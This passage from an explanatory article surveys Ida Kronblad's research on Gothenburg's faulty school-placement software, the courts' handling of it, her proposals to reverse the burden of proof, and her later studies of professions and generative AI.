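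Her profiles give no start date for either post, and they differ on her present title. The University of Gothenburg lists her as "Researcher", while the Stockholm profile lists her as a postdoctoral researcher in Gothenburg. Gothenburg's title is more likely to be current, because the university employs her and its page includes a publication from 2026. Both posts belong to the Swedish Center for Digital Innovation (SCDI), so she stayed in the same research centre when she moved. SCDI has people at both institutions, according to its profile of her and the Stockholm one.

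Kronblad has studied the school placements in two projects. With Lisen Selander of the University of Gothenburg and Sirkka Jarvenpaa of the University of Texas, she looked at how the people affected find out that an algorithm is involved. With Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring of the Stockholm School of Economics, she asked why public institutions did not notice or correct the errors.

### How people discover an algorithm

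*Awakening to algorithmic transgressions* (2023), by Selander, Jarvenpaa and Kronblad, appeared in the proceedings of the Academy of Management. It concerns "non-users", people who are affected by a system's decisions but never operate it. Parents in Gothenburg were non-users. Each family knew only its own address, school choices and result, and the city had not told them that software was involved.

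One strange school placement could be bad luck or a clerk's mistake. If a hundred children from the same neighbourhood get schools across a river, a faulty rule is a better explanation, but parents can see this only by comparing results with each other. Someone with technical skill then has to work out what the rule was. Kronblad adds in her chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad that people also need social and emotional resources to collect data from others, interest the press and keep going. She concludes that challenging such a decision is "virtually impossible" for one person and takes a group.

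This fits what happened in Gothenburg, where parents at one school spent the first weekend comparing placements. But those parents could call each other because their children were in the same class, and one of them was a former lawyer writing a doctorate on digitalization. People who apply for a welfare benefit usually don't know the other applicants. If a system's errors are small or its victims scattered, there may be no complaint and nothing for researchers to study, so the Gothenburg case, which people did notice, probably makes discovery look easier than it usually is.

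### How simple software becomes a black box

*When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms*, which Kronblad wrote with Essén and Mähring, appeared in *MIS Quarterly* in 2024. A black box is a system whose results people can see but whose workings they cannot, usually for technical reasons. For example, a machine-learning model may contain so many calculations that even its developers can't say why it produced a certain answer. The Gothenburg software was much simpler, but parents, politicians and judges never got to see how it worked. Kronblad compares it to a white box that somebody has wrapped in black paper.

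The three researchers call the wrapping "organizational ignoring". *Justice blind to algorithms?*, a Stockholm School of Economics announcement about the project, uses the term for institutions keeping themselves and others from seeing an algorithm's faults instead of dealing with them. The school credits the team with coining the term, but the idea is older. Kronblad cites earlier research on how people disregard information that does not fit their view of the world or would be too awkward to act on. When many people do this at once, or keep doing it, a whole organization and those around it can lose sight of a problem, which is known as "macro-ignoring".

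The paper is a case study of the Gothenburg system, and SCDI's *When justice is blind to algorithms* (2024) calls the study "in-depth". When Kronblad retells the argument in her chapter, she relies on the city auditors' report, the court's judgment, her own appeals and what she saw as a parent. A case study of this kind can show how one event led to another, but not how often public bodies behave this way.

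She describes three practices, each of which hides the system from somebody else.

**Avoidance** hid the system's faults from the school authority. The authority ignored warnings and made few spot checks, which Kronblad reads as blind faith in a system it did not understand. It had reason to fear that administrators would alter results when parents were pressing for places, but it could have given staff read-only access to the placements.

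The authority **concealed** the system from the public and from the politicians in charge of the schools. It withheld the code, called the software mere decision support, and told the politicians too little. Without knowing how the system worked, families had little to put in an appeal.

**Denial** occurred in the courts and, more widely, in a society that had not adapted its procedures to automated decisions. Kronblad sees the court's handling of the burden of proof as a failure to recognise how much power the software had given the city.

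The three practices do more damage together than separately, as the earlier example of Erik shows. Erik loses his place to Anna, who lives across the river, because the software ignores the water. His parents suspect something like this and ask the school authority, but the staff do not know because they have not compared the software's distances with the real walking distances. The parents then ask for the code and get no answer. When they go to court, the judges want them to prove what the code does, a demand that is so damaging only because the city has kept the code to itself. A proper check by the staff, release of the code or a request for it from the judges would probably have exposed the fault.

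The evidence is strongest for avoidance, because the auditors documented the warnings and the missing checks. It is also fairly good for concealment, although it does not show why the city withheld the code. Kronblad leaves the motive open in the FEPS essay, writing that users can blackbox a system "intentionally or unintentionally".

Denial is harder to establish, because judges who apply the normal burden of proof may understand that the claimant is at a disadvantage and still think the law requires that burden. Kronblad writes that the court kept to the old rules "rather than updating the law", but changing the law is mainly a task for parliament. She argues more convincingly that the judges could have requested the code under existing rules. This part of the argument still depends on one reasoned judgment.

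The judgment also went against one of the three researchers. Neither SCDI nor the Stockholm School of Economics mentions this when presenting the paper. Kronblad discloses it in the 2025 chapter, where she tells the story of the lawsuit in the first person and explains in a note that the text draws on her own experiences, her own data collection and the joint projects. She thanks her colleagues for help in mapping and analysing the case and takes sole responsibility for the chapter.

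Working with Essén and Mähring was a sensible precaution, because neither had sued the city. It matters most for the claim that the judges were "blind", which no outside body has found, whereas the auditors reached their conclusions about the school authority independently of Kronblad. The argument about the judges is serious, but a reader should know that it comes from Kronblad, who lost the case, and her co-authors.

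The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences chose the project as one of 103 it considered especially promising. The academy was looking for research that could create value through new business, new methods or effects on society. Its choice is therefore stronger evidence that the work might be useful than that the analysis of the court is right.

### Social and legal injustice

The paper distinguishes social injustice from legal injustice. Social injustice is the unfair distribution of public resources, which in Gothenburg meant school places. Legal injustice arises when the legal system can't correct that unfair distribution. For example, two cities might use the same faulty software to assign school places. In one, a court finds the fault in June and the city redoes the placements before school starts. In the other, the court dismisses the case and the children stay where they are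 for three years. Social injustice occurs in both cities, but legal injustice occurs only in the second.

Kronblad considers the legal injustice the more serious of the two. She argues that public bodies will make mistakes when they try new technology, and that people can live with those mistakes as long as somebody corrects them. If the courts can't, the right to appeal has no practical effect and people lose trust in the law. Her ranking makes sense for deciding what to reform, since a court that can examine software would help with the next faulty system too, whether it allocates school places or housing benefit. A parent whose child spends two hours a day on trams and buses might still rank the two injustices differently.

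### Her proposals

Kronblad calls automated administration "fundamentally a good thing" and thinks the public sector needs it to use limited resources carefully. Software can also find combinations of school places that a person with a spreadsheet would miss. Some of her work is about helping municipalities digitalize. *Making the Little Brother Matter as Much as the Big One* (2025), which she wrote with Marcus Rönnquist Matteby and Nataliya Berbyuk Lindström, deals with fair partnerships between municipalities undergoing digital transformation together.

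Karim Jebari, another contributor to Vinge and Fjaestad, is more doubtful that AI should make public decisions at all. Jebari worries partly that AI trained on past outcomes will repeat their bias. This objection does not apply to the Gothenburg software, which was not trained on past outcomes, but it would apply to many newer systems.

Kronblad's first proposal is to reverse the burden of proof in cases about algorithms. The public body would have to show that its system was lawful, instead of the citizen having to show that it was unlawful. In Gothenburg, the city would have had to show that the software measured walking distance and took proper account of parents' choices. According to the city's own auditors, the software did neither, so the city would very likely have lost. Kronblad also expects the rule to change how public bodies behave before any lawsuit, because they would have a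 reason to understand software they might have to defend in court.

She prefers reversing the burden of proof to relying on transparency alone. Publishing the code would help, but most parents can't read code, and those who can would still need the data on every other child to check a placement. If the burden were reversed, the organization that bought the system would do that work, and it can call the system's developers.

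The chapter does not say what a citizen would have to show before the burden of proof moved to the authority. If a bare complaint were enough, an authority might have to defend its software against every disappointed parent. It seems more workable to require some sign that the system has gone wrong, such as the list of odd placements that Kronblad gave the court. The data also includes other children's home addresses, so a judge or an independent expert might have to examine it in private. Neither problem is a good reason to leave the burden on the citizen.

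Her second proposal is a way to correct systematic errors. An appeal normally deals with the decision about one person, and she points out that a faulty placement may result from another placement "five steps down the chain". If Erik's parents appeal, a court may look at the walk to Hill School, find it acceptable and stop there. Kronblad wants courts to be able to examine the code, so that a ruling would help everyone the code had affected.

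Her own case suggests that the first proposal matters more. She had already asked for a review of the whole process, and she lost because she could not prove her claims. A new right to challenge code would not have helped her unless the burden of proof had also shifted. The second proposal also needs a remedy. She does not say in the chapter what a court should order if it finds the code unlawful in November, when the children have been at their new schools for three months. Rerunning the allocation would help some of them but force others to change schools again. A court could instead order the city to offer places as they become free or to pay compensation, but these are different kinds of justice, and someone would have to choose between them.

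Both proposals concern court procedure more than technology, and Kronblad says that complicated new rules for AI are not necessarily the answer. Mähring hopes that the legal framework in the *MIS Quarterly* paper will lead to more accountable practices and guide legal protection. The editors of the book also suggest "algorithmic auditing", in which an impartial body would check that a public algorithm does what its owner says it does and nothing else, much as accountants check a company's books, without citizens having to sue first. But an auditor also needs the power to get errors corrected. Gothenburg's city auditors found the faults that the court had missed, but most of the children stayed in the schools where they had been placed.

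### Algorithm or bureaucracy?

Kronblad has taken the case to a wider public. She wrote a Swedish opinion piece, which SCDI's *Algorithmic injustice* describes as a warning that the courts handle automated decisions and digital evidence poorly. In November 2025 she took part in a FEPS event in Brussels on AI's power over decisions. On 30 April 2026, exactly six years after the city published the placements, *The Guardian* ran her article "I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won."

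In the article she compares Gothenburg with two larger scandals. The British Post Office trusted an accounting system, Horizon, which made it look as if hundreds of people who ran post offices had stolen money. The Dutch tax authority used a system that wrongly marked thousands of parents as fraudsters. She writes that in both cases the errors went on for years behind "a veil of technical complexity and institutional defensiveness".

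Tim Worstall replied in *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank. He argues that people in every organization make stupid mistakes, such as forgetting a river, but that the real harm comes from the years in which officials refuse to admit the mistake. He therefore wants to limit what bureaucracies do, rather than what algorithms do, because markets punish errors from outside and bureaucracies face nothing comparable.

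Kronblad and Worstall agree more about what went wrong than Worstall's title implies. Kronblad also says that the Gothenburg system was simple and contained no AI, and her main academic paper on the case is about how officials and judges behaved. She doesn't want to stop using algorithms either. They disagree about whether it mattered that the faulty rule was in software.

The bureaucracy was at fault, but the software made the fault larger and easier to hide. The software therefore mattered, though less than the phrase "algorithmic injustice" suggests. Clerks following a manual with the rule "measure in a straight line" would also have sent children across the river. Vinge and Fjaestad note in their introduction that all bureaucracy can be seen as an algorithm, since officials apply set rules to cases. But parents can read a manual, and a clerk who places a child by hand may notice the river.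 In Gothenburg the rule was hidden in code, and the software applied it across the city before most officials had looked at a single result.

Worstall's remedy is less convincing. Competition could produce better schools or software, but somebody would still have to decide which of two children gets the last place at a popular school, and the losing family can't take its business to a rival authority. Private suppliers can also produce bad software, as a leading computer company did with Horizon. Worstall is right that organizations need correction from outside, but courts are supposed to provide it, and Kronblad's reforms are meant to make them able to do so.

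The comparison with the other scandals is useful up to a point, because the institutions reacted in similar ways but the technology and the harm were different. Johan Hirschfeldt describes the Dutch case in the same book, along with Robodebt, an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. The Australian government did not follow its own lawyers' advice that the scheme had no legal basis, and officials did not take staff warnings seriously, which looks very much like avoidance. The Dutch system gave no reason for selecting a family for investigation. But it used machine learning to score people for risk, and both governments were demanding money from people on low incomes.

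### Professions and generative AI

Kronblad has also continued to study lawyers and other professionals. *Difficulties to digitalize* (2023), written with Johanna Pregmark and Rita Berggren, is about "ambidexterity" in law firms, meaning the ability to run the present business well while developing the next one. For example, a partner may have to decide whether an associate should spend three hours on billable work or on learning a new tool that may benefit the firm in two years. *Adapting to learn and learning to adapt* (2025), written with Anna Jonsson and Frida Pemer, addresses a related question for professional service firms in general.

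She has also returned to writing about courts. Chalmers' list of her publications includes *When digitalization hit the court* (2025), another paper with Pregmark, on how to turn the turbulence of digitalization into opportunities. *Courts and the Pandemic* (2025), her chapter in a book about the Swedish welfare state during Covid-19, combines her two subjects, virtual trials and algorithmic injustice.

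Her newest subject is generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. In *Generative AI Beyond the Hype*, Kronblad, Jonsson and Pemer (2024) start from the fact that people can easily mistake its output for human work, which they think puts professionals and their firms at risk. The risk is clear in law, where clients often judge a firm by its reputation. If a client can get a contract review from a chatbot that reads just like the firm's, the firm has to explain why its review is worth the higher price. It may have a good answer, such as fewer mistakes or somebody to hold responsible, but clients can't see this from the text alone.

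The contract software in Kronblad's thesis left a lawyer to assess the risks. Generative AI can write that assessment too, which threatens what researchers on professions call a jurisdiction, the area of work a profession claims as its own. Kronblad used the term in the title of a 2026 book chapter, *Jurisdictions in Jeopardy*, about professionals, hybrid work and generative AI.

In January 2026, Jonsson and Kronblad published *Let's have a chat about ChatGPT*, a study of how people in academia have received, used and understood generative AI.
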